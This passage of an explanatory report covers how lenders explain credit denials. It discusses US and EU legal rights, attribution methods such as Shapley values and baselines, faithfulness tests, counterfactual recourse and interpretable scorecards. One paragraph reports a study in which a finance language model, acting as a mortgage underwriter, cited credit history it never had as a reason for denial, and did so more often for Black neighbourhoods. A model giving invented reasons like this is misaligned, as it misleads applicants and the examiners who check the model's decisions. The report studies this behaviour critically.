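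The dispute is about what Congress meant in ECOA. The CFPB argues that the statute's words do not cover unintended effects and that the regulation must match them. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 1971 as recognizing disparate impact, and that regulators of both parties accepted this reading for about 50 years. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court looked for words that refer to the consequences of an action and not only to the person's state of mind. The Act's wording will therefore probably matter more than how long regulators accepted that reading. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the CFPB's view will not decide the matter.

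Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C., before the rule took effect, arguing partly that the CFPB had allowed only 32 days for comments and had not properly answered the more than 60,000 it received. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, describes the Massachusetts case, which NCLC's lawyers are helping to bring. Both suits also challenge the weakening of protections against lenders discouraging people from applying for credit, and new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

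### What bank examiners look at

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands these models well enough to avoid losing money or breaking the law. From 2011, the main US standard was SR 11-7, which described how banks should develop, test and oversee models.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) promised not to criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance. It also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit scoring models.

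SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The regulators called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they would ask for public comment on them. Better Markets objects that the exclusion leaves banks to police the systems people understand least, and notes that SR 11-7 had treated qualities like complexity as grounds for more caution. A contributor to American Banker accepted that the old standard suited statistical models and fitted language models badly, but objected to removing it before a replacement was ready.

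The exclusion probably matters less for lending decisions today than Better Markets suggests, because SR 26-2 still covers the scorecards and gradient-boosted trees that lenders mostly use. It would matter more if lenders adopted systems like the CredWise prototype.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. Following the wording of a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (OCC, 2026). The term would therefore cover a bank's old and fairly simple chatbot as well as machines that far outperform people.

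The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, not to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also states the OCC's position that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The duty to send accurate reasons therefore applies whether a bank uses a language model or a scorecard. The framework itself creates no enforceable requirements.

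Better Markets criticized the OCC's AI guidance on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the framework does not address the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also said the OCC had failed to make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible and had been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

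The complaint about inconsistency has some merit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category or require a separate "risk appetite" (a stated limit on how much risk the bank will accept) for it, but then suggests that boards may set one. The two statements are compatible, but an examiner could reasonably wonder which approach to encourage. The disagreement about explanations is mostly about enforcement. The OCC leaves the existing duty to give reasons in place and tells examiners that AI may make it harder to meet. Better Markets wants lenders to prove, before using a model, that it can produce specific and accurate reasons for each refusal.

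### The European right to an explanation

In Europe, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organization what personal data it holds about them. If the organization makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organization can rely on them only in certain circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the person can generally contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

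In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA had argued that only the lender had made a decision about OQ. Under that reading, the only company able to explain the score would have had no duty to do so.

The ruling did not settle how much an agency has to disclose. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes national decisions that gave applicants fairly little information. An Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the general weights it used across all cases, not the reasons for one person's result. An Austrian court took a similar view. Courts also held that companies did not have to disclose enough for someone to recalculate their own score.

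The Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

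The company had also relied on trade secrecy, but the court decided that a trade secret is not an automatic reason to refuse disclosure. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling makes it hard to argue that general weights are always sufficient.

The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, is more direct. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from November 20, 2026. Because automation only has to be "involved", borrowers don't need to show that software decided alone or that the lender relied heavily on a score. Lenders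 must also base their assessment only on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate for the loan. That could rule out some of the shopping data that US regulators have mainly required lenders to disclose.

The AI Act classes credit scoring systems as high-risk and adds duties for the companies that build and use them. Developers must give lenders enough information to interpret a system's output, and people must be able to oversee the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

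Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Górski argues that it does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. But this exclusion applies only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so a borrower whose loan falls outside the directive might still try to rely on Article 86.

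### Should a lender explain the model or justify the decision?

Górski thinks even a good technical explanation doesn't give applicants the information they need. For example, a bank might tell someone that being 55 contributed 40% towards their rejection. An engineer might use that figure to find a fault in the model, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the bank was allowed to use age, why it thought age mattered, or what to do next.

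The argument rests on an old philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. When a judge decides a case, the parties expect the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the result, not an account of the judge's mental processes. Górski compares a credit score to expert evidence. A Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided, and a bank that relies on a scoring agency should not be able to do so either. The bank should set out the facts it relied on, the legal and contractual rules it applied, and how these led to the refusal, in enough detail for the applicant to challenge it.

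As evidence, Górski cites studies in which people struggled to understand the output of explanation methods. Several involved lawyers looking at highlighted passages of text or at tax cases, so they are weak evidence about loan applicants reading a short list of financial reasons. The legal argument is stronger. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what the bank was entitled to consider, which cannot be learned from calculating feature weights.

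The danger is that a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with the model's output. Lipton illustrates this with an admissions office that claimed to reward "leadership." A judge's reasoning differs from a bank's letter because the parties can usually appeal, and a higher court will test the reasons. Górski suggests that language models might eventually write the justifications, using technical explanations and a set of logical rules, but acknowledges that these models can state false information as fact. A justification is useful to the applicant only if it gives the factors that really counted, so the lender still needs a faithful technical explanation to base it on. Despite the paper's title, Górski asks for both a justification and a technical explanation.

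US law already requires lenders to state accurately the factors behind a decision, but not to justify using them. Górski cites European guidance that would have companies explain why they consider a category of data relevant. The official commentary to Regulation B specifically excuses lenders from doing this.

### What a refused applicant can demand

| Applicant's question | United States | European Union |
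|---|---|---|
| Do I have to ask for an explanation? | The lender must send its reasons or explain how to get them | Yes, in general |
| Does it matter whether software made the decision? | No | Yes, although automation only has to be involved under the credit directive |
| Which facts counted against me? | The principal reasons, stated specifically and accurately | How the company used my data to reach the result |
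| Why does a particular fact matter? | The lender need not say | The explanation must cover the logic and its effect on the decision |
| Can a person reconsider the decision? | ECOA gives no such right | Yes, for automated decisions |
| Can the company cite trade secrecy? | It must still give the principal reasons | An authority or court weighs the competing interests |

A lender would have given an American in OQ's position its main reasons, or offered to, even if she didn't know she had a right to them. Because a credit agency was involved, the lender's letter would also have named the agency and given her score and the factors that lowered it most. She could have disputed a false entry, but ECOA would not have given her the right to have someone at the lender look at her application again.

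In Europe, OQ had to ask for an explanation and then go to court. Someone in her position now has a stronger claim. If the lender drew strongly on the score, SCHUFA has to explain how it used that person's data, and it can no longer refuse just by citing trade secrecy. The applicant can also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. But a European applicant who doesn't ask may learn less than an American who reads the lender's letter giving its reasons.

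## How are the reasons for a credit denial calculated, and are they accurate?

To write a refusal letter, a US lender has to turn a model's score into a few reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with some standard and list the largest shortfalls. With gradient-boosted trees, it has to calculate each feature's contribution separately for every applicant. Several choices in this process affect which reasons the letter lists.

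### From a score to a letter

In a common procedure that FinRegLab describes, the lender starts with a feature attribution, a list of numbers measuring how much each feature contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference baseline, such as a group of approved borrowers. In FinRegLab's example, the four largest numbers all belong to measures of late card payments, covering bank cards and store cards over 30 and 90 days. If the lender picked the top four, every reason on the denial letter would be about late card payments.

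So the lender usually groups related features under one reason, adds up their contributions, and ranks the totals:

| Reason | Contributions of its features | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit cards | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Credit utilization too high | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.10 |

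The denial letter normally gives the top four or five reasons. If the lender refused the applicant under a fixed rule against recent bankruptcies, the letter must also list the bankruptcy, even though the model played no part in that refusal.

Finally, the lender puts the reasons into words. Some lenders replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit." This step can turn a correct calculation into a false statement. For example, that sentence would be wrong for someone the model marked down for using very little credit. Lenders can avoid this by constraining the model so that a higher value of a feature either always raises the score or always lowers it, or by writing separate reasons for high and low values.

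### Compared with whom?

An attribution explains the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score, so it depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for credit use, 15 for length of credit history and 30 for recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see the person's file).

| | Credit use | Length of history | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
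| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Maximum possible | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| Shortfall from the maximum | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Average applicant | 45 | 20 | 38 |
| Shortfall from the average | 25 | 5 | 8 |

Credit use is the main reason whether the lender compares the applicant with the maximum or the average. The second reason is length of history if the lender uses the maximum, and inquiries if it uses the average. Most people fall far short of the maximum for history, so a short history does little to distinguish this applicant.

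The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two baselines: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. It also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. FinRegLab says some lenders use the maximum because they don't have to recalculate it whenever they move the cutoff. The example shows that the maximum does not always give similar results.

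Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline close to the cutoff, because applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. By that argument the maximum is a poor choice, since nobody needs a perfect score to get a loan. Shanklin and colleagues apply the same argument to a procedure for writing denial notices that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and the bank later filed a patent application for. The procedure allows a baseline near the cutoff, but the researchers illustrated it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

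Even when declined applicants are compared with people who just passed, the reasons depend on which of those people are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records using a risk formula they had written, so they knew each person's true risk. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Switching from a random 50 to the 50 whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, changed it for only about 7%.

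One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When the applicant was compared with random applicants near the passing score, late payments were the main reason for the denial, because that group also used 53% of their limits on average but only 54% of them had a late account. The main reason changed to card use when the comparison was with more similar applicants near the passing score, who all had a late account but used only 27% of their limits.

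The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and compared with the random group, this long history was the second-largest factor against them. The calculation was correct, because Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made short histories less risky for people who use a lot of their credit. But an applicant would be baffled to see "length of credit history" given as a reason. The researchers chose this case because its main reason shifted unusually far.

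### Shapley values and interactions

Most lenders that explain complex models after the fact now use some version of the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the earnings of a team. Imagine starting with the baseline's record and switching its features to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's effect on the score may depend on which others have already switched, so the Shapley value averages its effect over every possible order. For feature i:

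φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values calculated for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline.

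Suppose a model deducts points according to this rule:

points lost = 60·A·B + 40·C

A is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, B is 1 if they use most of their credit, and C is 1 if they have a recent late payment. Otherwise, each is 0. An applicant with all three scores 100 points lower than one with none.

A short history lowers the score by 60 points if heavy card use has already been added, and otherwise doesn't change it. Heavy use comes before short history in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value of a short history is 30 points. By the same reasoning, heavy use also gets 30. The late payment lowers the score by 40 points in every order, so its Shapley value is 40.

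A lender could instead ask how many points the applicant would recover if one condition went away and the others stayed.

| Condition | Shapley value | Points recovered by removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 30 | 60 |
| Heavy card use | 30 | 60 |
| Late payment | 40 | 40 |

The late payment ranks first among the reasons by Shapley value and last by removal. Both calculations describe the same model correctly. The removal figures add up to 160, although the applicant lost only 100 points, because they include the shared penalty twice.

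Shanklin and colleagues use a similar example to question the Wells Fargo procedure, which ranks reasons by Shapley value. In their example, a notice limited to two reasons leaves out both interacting factors, though fixing either would help the applicant more than fixing anything on the notice. If the high card balance were a mistake in the credit file, nothing on the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

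Removal can also miss real reasons. If the 60-point penalty applied to anyone with a short history *or* heavy card use, removing only one would recover no points, so neither would appear as a reason. Shapley values would still assign 30 points to each. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not settle which method to use, because a lender must identify the principal reasons but not say how much each one counted. In practice, a letter with space for four reasons would include all three conditions in this example. The choice of method matters most when an applicant has more weaknesses than the letter can list.

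### Features that overlap

Credit files contain many versions of the same fact, which can also push an important reason down the list. Suppose a late payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points, but the model splits the effect equally between two nearly identical measures of lateness. Each measure then accounts for 20 points and ranks below a credit inquiry that accounts for 30. Adding the two measures together makes lateness the top reason.

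Some features are also calculated from others. A card's utilization is its balance divided by its limit, so a method that changes only one of the three makes the model score a record that could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch all three together. This keeps the record possible, but the lender can't tell from the result whether to give "high balance" or "low limit" as the reason.

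A reason's Shapley value can also depend on whether the lender groups features before or after the calculation. FinRegLab says that lenders can calculate a value for each feature and then add up the values within each group. The group totals still add up to the whole gap, but Sudjianto and Burakov note that a group's total may not match the value it would get as a single unit. Suppose a model deducts 60 points only when three features all meet certain conditions, and two of those features belong to the same reason. Dividing the penalty equally among the features gives the two reasons 40 and 20 points, while dividing it equally between the reasons gives them 30 each. Some lenders use Owen values, a version of Shapley values that takes account of groups of related features.

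A feature can also contribute a lot to a score while adding little information to the rest of the file. Lenders have long used a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how common a category is among people who defaulted and people who didn't. It gives 85% credit utilization the same value for someone with a clean 15-year file as for someone with a two-year file full of late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov's *conditional* weight of evidence measures what a feature adds for one particular applicant, given everything else in the file. If people with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time, and learning the applicant's card use raises that to 20%, the odds of default rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, is the conditional weight of evidence.

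To estimate it for a boosted model, they trained a second model to predict the full model's probabilities without the feature in question, then compared the two. In the simulation, the estimates had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 when the second model was trained directly on who defaulted. The method depends on the full model being accurate, which it was in the simulation. They also tried it on real applications for home equity credit, but had no true values to check the results against.

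Sudjianto and Burakov state that this number is not a reason to list in a denial notice. If a model uses two identical measures of late payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get zero even if late payment caused the denial. An analyst could still use the number to check whether a feature that greatly lowers an applicant's score gives the lender much information about that applicant.

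### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

Some reasons are false by any definition. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models as mortgage underwriters, using pairs of applications that differed only in the neighbourhood. One finance model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history as a reason for denial even though it had no information about anyone's credit. Among Georgia applications that it denied in both versions, it cited credit history 52.6% of the time when the home was in a Black neighbourhood and 45.9% when it was in a white one. These results are a good argument against asking a language model to write its own reasons.

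Feature attributions are calculated from the model's actual outputs, so they are unlikely to fail in this way, but it is harder to say what would make one faithful. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published tests and show that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the features an explanation lists and measures how much the score changes. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those features and measures how much of the score remains.

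Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in the earlier example. Suppose the letter has room for only one reason. Removing the short history raises the score by 60 points and removing the late payment raises it by 40, so the short history is the better reason by comprehensiveness. But a short history alone doesn't lower the score, while a late payment alone lowers it by 40, so the late payment is the better reason by sufficiency.

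The two tests check different claims, and Shanklin and colleagues don't think either test is defective. When a lender gives "short history" as a reason, it could mean that the refusal depended on the short history, or that the short history would have been enough on its own to cause the refusal. A lender that calls its reasons faithful therefore needs to say which claim it is making and why that claim suits a credit notice.

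*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, is the most extensive practical test. The researchers built four models from credit bureau data to predict credit card default. Two were simple, including a logistic regression. The two complex models, boosted trees and a neural network, used 652 features each. The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whom the boosted-tree model gave more than a 10% chance of default. Five technology companies and four open-source tools identified four features that drove each refusal.

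Blattner and colleagues checked these answers in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named features. If the model approved that applicant, something else must have been important in the refusal. Second, they changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted default risk fell.

The table compares three ways of picking features: tools that choose those with the most harmful Shapley values, tools that use LIME, and random selection. LIME explains a decision about an applicant by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to that applicant's.

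| Method | Complex models: matching applicants approved | Complex models: change in default risk | Logistic regression: matching applicants approved | Logistic regression: change in default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

Shapley values did much better than LIME on the complex models, where LIME was barely better than chance. On the logistic regression, Shapley values did better on the matching test, but LIME did better when the researchers changed the features. So the disagreement between tests that Shanklin and colleagues describe also occurs with real credit data.

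Small decisions about how to use a tool also mattered. Two tools ranked features by the size of their Shapley values, ignoring whether each feature had helped or hurt the applicant. A lender using such a tool could list one of the applicant's strengths as a reason for refusal. With the worse of the two tools, the complex models approved 24% of the matching applicants.

Even the better Shapley-based tools often picked different features. On average, any two of them shared only 1.8 of their four features for the complex models, and 2.4 for the logistic regression. Much of the disagreement was between closely related features, such as two measures of card balance. When Blattner and colleagues counted features of the same broad type as matches, the average for the complex models rose to 2.25.

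These results support using Shapley values over LIME for complex credit models, but they don't show that the reasons in real denial letters are accurate. Nobody knew the true reasons for each decision, so Blattner and colleagues could only compare the tools with one another and with randomly chosen or closely related features. The credit bureau had also hidden some of the features' names, so the researchers could not test how lenders group or word the reasons.

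Lenders have moved in the direction the study suggested. FinRegLab reported in 2026 that they increasingly use Shapley values, in versions suited to particular kinds of model. It also reported wide agreement that lenders should not build a second, simpler model to imitate the first and then explain the imitation instead.

FinRegLab has since adapted the 2023 test to cover whole reasons. The lender replaces all of a refused applicant's features behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant. The score should improve and the reason should move down the list. In the example with four measures of late card payments, setting all four to zero removes that reason from the letter. The lender then does the same for reasons that were not in the letter, to see whether replacing the features behind any of them would have improved the score more.

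This is better than changing one feature at a time, because related features change together and the new values come from a real person. But it is a removal test, so in the example with the 60-point penalty it would rank short history above the late payment, which Shapley values rank first. A lender that ranks reasons by Shapley values and checks them this way is using two definitions of a principal reason, so it should expect some disagreements that are not errors.

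### What would have changed the decision?

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the altered record x′ that is closest to the applicant's record x and that the lender would accept:

minimize distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ cutoff

where f is the predicted chance of default. If x′ is also something the applicant could achieve, it offers recourse, meaning a realistic way to get a different decision.

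Sometimes the applicant only needs to correct an error in their credit file. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes adverse action notices as part of a broader system that gives people recourse when a decision relied on inaccurate data. An ordinary list of reasons can be enough for this if it is specific. For example, someone who has never had a mortgage would recognize an error if the notice listed "delinquency on a mortgage."

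If the credit file is accurate, the reasons for a denial may be a poor guide to what the applicant should do next. An old bankruptcy might be the main reason, and the lender must say so, but the applicant can't undo it. Paying down a credit card might be the quickest way to get approved, even if card use was only the third reason.

Blattner and colleagues tested this by asking companies to find a way for each of the 3,000 refused applicants to qualify within 12 months, ideally by changing no more than four features. Some companies adjusted the features with the highest Shapley values by trial and error. One looked for a group of approved people that the applicant could most easily come to resemble, and others used automated searches.

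On average, the suggested changes would have won approval for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression and 36% under the boosted trees. For the boosted trees, the suggestions averaged 62 changes per person. One company's suggestions would have won approval for 98% of applicants under the boosted trees, but only by changing an average of 235 features. The suggested changes also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For about a third of applicants, a company's list of reasons and its list of changes had no feature in common.

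In a 2020 paper, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that both counterfactual explanations and lists of principal reasons rest on hidden assumptions, including assumptions about what people can change. The results above support their argument.

One assumption is that a person could make the suggested change to a feature, but about a quarter of the changes suggested for the boosted trees were larger than any that Blattner and colleagues had observed in a year. Another is that a person can change one feature without affecting the others. Someone told to reduce their card balances might do so with a personal loan, which could cancel out much of the benefit. The companies knew how much each feature usually changed in a year, but not which ones tended to change together. Blattner and colleagues say this could make the suggested paths look too easy or too hard. The data alone cannot show how a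 real action would affect the whole file, because that depends on cause and effect.

Any advice about next year also assumes that the lender will still be using the same model and cutoff.

The objection is weaker when a notice only describes a past decision. "Recent bankruptcy" can be an accurate reason even though the applicant can do nothing about it. It becomes misleading if the applicant reads the list as advice, an easy mistake when lenders and regulators say that notices are partly meant to help people improve their credit.

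The poor results for complex models may also overstate the problem. Blattner and colleagues chose refused applicants at random, so some were so far from qualifying that no realistic advice would have got them a card within a year. People who narrowly missed the cutoff probably have better options. Blattner and colleagues also suggest working with groups of related features. A lender could go further by starting from an action, such as paying $2,000 off a card, then recalculating every feature it affects and checking whether the new score meets the cutoff.

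### A lender's freedom to choose

Before sending a denial letter, a lender chooses an attribution method, a baseline, a way to group features, and the wording. It could use these choices to avoid an awkward reason without writing anything strictly false. For example, it could pick the baseline that makes the reason look least important, or divide the features behind it among several smaller reasons so that none reaches the top four. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the ambiguity of post hoc explanations can let companies select ones that are hard to contest. None of these studies looked for lenders doing this deliberately, and a lender could also end up with a convenient explanation by keeping its software's default settings.

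Shanklin and colleagues propose that lenders state which definition of faithfulness they use and justify it for credit notices. An examiner could then dispute that choice. FinRegLab recommends that lenders choose the method, baseline and groups while developing the model, assign nearly every feature to no more than one reason, and have compliance or legal staff review sample notices before the model is used. These steps would make it harder to adjust the method for a particular applicant, though a lender could still choose a method that suits its own interests and apply it to everyone.

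Standard wording would leave less room for vagueness. Some lenders have asked the CFPB to expand its short, decades-old list of sample reasons. Others want to keep their flexibility, partly because they worry that a fixed list would discourage them from using new kinds of data.

Examiners could also test how much the lender's choice of baseline matters by recalculating the reasons in a sample of its letters with other baselines that the rules allow. If the leading reason changed for a third of applicants, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the lender would need a good argument for the baseline it chose.

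## Can lenders use models simple enough to read directly?

Many of the difficulties with denial letters come from explaining a model that nobody can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) that people making high-stakes decisions should avoid such models and use ones that people can understand without a separate explanation.

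### Rudin's argument

Rudin treats a post hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use it to make the decisions and discard the black box. But an imitation that agrees with the black box for, say, 90% of applicants gives the other 10% a wrong explanation, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in. Even when the imitation reaches the same decision as the black box, it may use different features.

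Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Lenders might accept a black box if it were much more accurate, but simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data is carefully prepared and the features already mean something to people, as debts and late payments do. A readable model can even lead to better predictions, because it helps people spot and fix mistakes in the data. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of 1% at most, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped significantly.

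Rudin's point about imitations applies less to Shapley values, because they are calculated from the black box's own outputs. But her complaint that explanations leave out too much does apply to them. In the earlier example with a shared 60-point penalty, a late payment ranked first or last depending on how a reason was defined.

An additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, avoids that dispute. Each feature's Shapley value equals the points the applicant would recover by changing that feature alone. The lender must still choose a baseline, and that choice can change the reasons even for a scorecard. The case for readable models depends heavily on their accuracy.

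### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO invited researchers to build an explainable model of credit risk. It released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against their homes. Each application had 23 features, mostly from credit bureau data. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and to explain both the whole model and individual predictions.

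The rules did not require a readable model, but Rudin and five colleagues built one anyway. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe how it combines 10 small scorecards, each using between one and four related features. Each scorecard gives its own probability of default, and the model converts a weighted sum of the 10 into a final probability. One of them uses only an "external risk estimate", for which higher values mean lower risk:

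| External risk estimate | Points towards default (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.80 |
| 64–70 | +1.02 |
| 71–75 | +0.27 |
| 76–80 | −0.33 |
| 81 or more | −1.09 |

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model mostly with black boxes they had trained themselves rather than with rival entries. Their model classified 73.8% of borrowers correctly and had an AUC of 0.806. XGBoost scored 73.2% and 0.800 with the same features divided into bands, but only 70.9% and 0.782 with the original features. Using bands also raised logistic regression's AUC from 0.771 to 0.801. The additive model's lead over XGBoost was much smaller than the variation between test rounds, so the result is best treated as a tie.

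FICO's experts evaluated the Duke team's entry and gave it the FICO Recognition Award. The team doubted that a company like FICO would want to publish such a model, since it might prefer to keep a "secret sauce".

The dataset was unusual in that about half of the borrowers defaulted, compared with 2.3% of those in Zhao and Cochran's test. The external risk estimate is itself a summary of other risk markers. Anyone can see how many points it adds, but not how it was calculated.

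### How to keep a model readable

A sparse scorecard uses only a few features and gives simple whole-number points for each. An algorithm can search for the best one by solving:

minimize average prediction error + λ × number of features used

λ is how much accuracy the developer will give up to use one fewer feature. Rudin describes a version whose weights must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. Developers can instead round the weights from a logistic regression, but this tends to be less accurate. Searching for the best model directly is computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets from many fields and found that the methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

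An explainable boosting machine replaces each feature's points with a curve. Researchers at Microsoft developed the method, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). Its formula is:

log-odds of default = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ is an optional grid for a pair of features. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, then does the same with the second, and so on. It repeats this cycle, sometimes for thousands of rounds, then adds up each feature's trees to get that feature's curve. To score an applicant, the lender reads one value from each curve or grid and adds the values.

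A grid can capture the earlier example, in which a late payment matters more for a heavy card user than for an occasional one, but not an effect that depends on three features at once.

Monotonic constraints force predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature increases. In the Duke team's model, a borrower with an estimate of 50 gets risk points for being below each of the thresholds 64, 71, 76 and 81. These points can't be negative, so a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk. Software for building boosted trees can enforce the same rule by rejecting splits that would break it.

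Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, shows why a monotonicity constraint is useful. An XGBoost model trained on Taiwanese credit card data sometimes predicted less risk as a borrower's payment delay got longer, so someone with a shorter delay could get a worse score than an otherwise identical person with a longer one. The constraint removed these dips in predicted risk.

Koklev tested constraints on five datasets with three boosted-tree programs. On average, they lowered AUC by 0.1% on more than a million Lending Club loans, 0.2% on 150,000 consumer credit records and 1.1% on the 30,000 Taiwanese accounts. The largest average loss, 2.4%, was on data from about 10,500 Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features. A large lender can therefore add constraints with very little loss of AUC, but they do not make boosted trees readable, because the model may still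 contain hundreds of trees.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compared models on loans from Lending Club, a former US peer-to-peer lender. It trained them on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) made a much wider comparison, with 33 methods and 14 datasets. The table compares their results with those from the FICO data and from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*.

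| Study | Data | Readable model's AUC | Boosted trees' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 10,000 home equity applications | Additive model: 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club loans with 87 features | Explainable boosting machine: 0.674 | 0.669 |
| *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* | 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts | Logistic regression: 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 14 datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers | Logistic regression: 0.715 | 0.750 |

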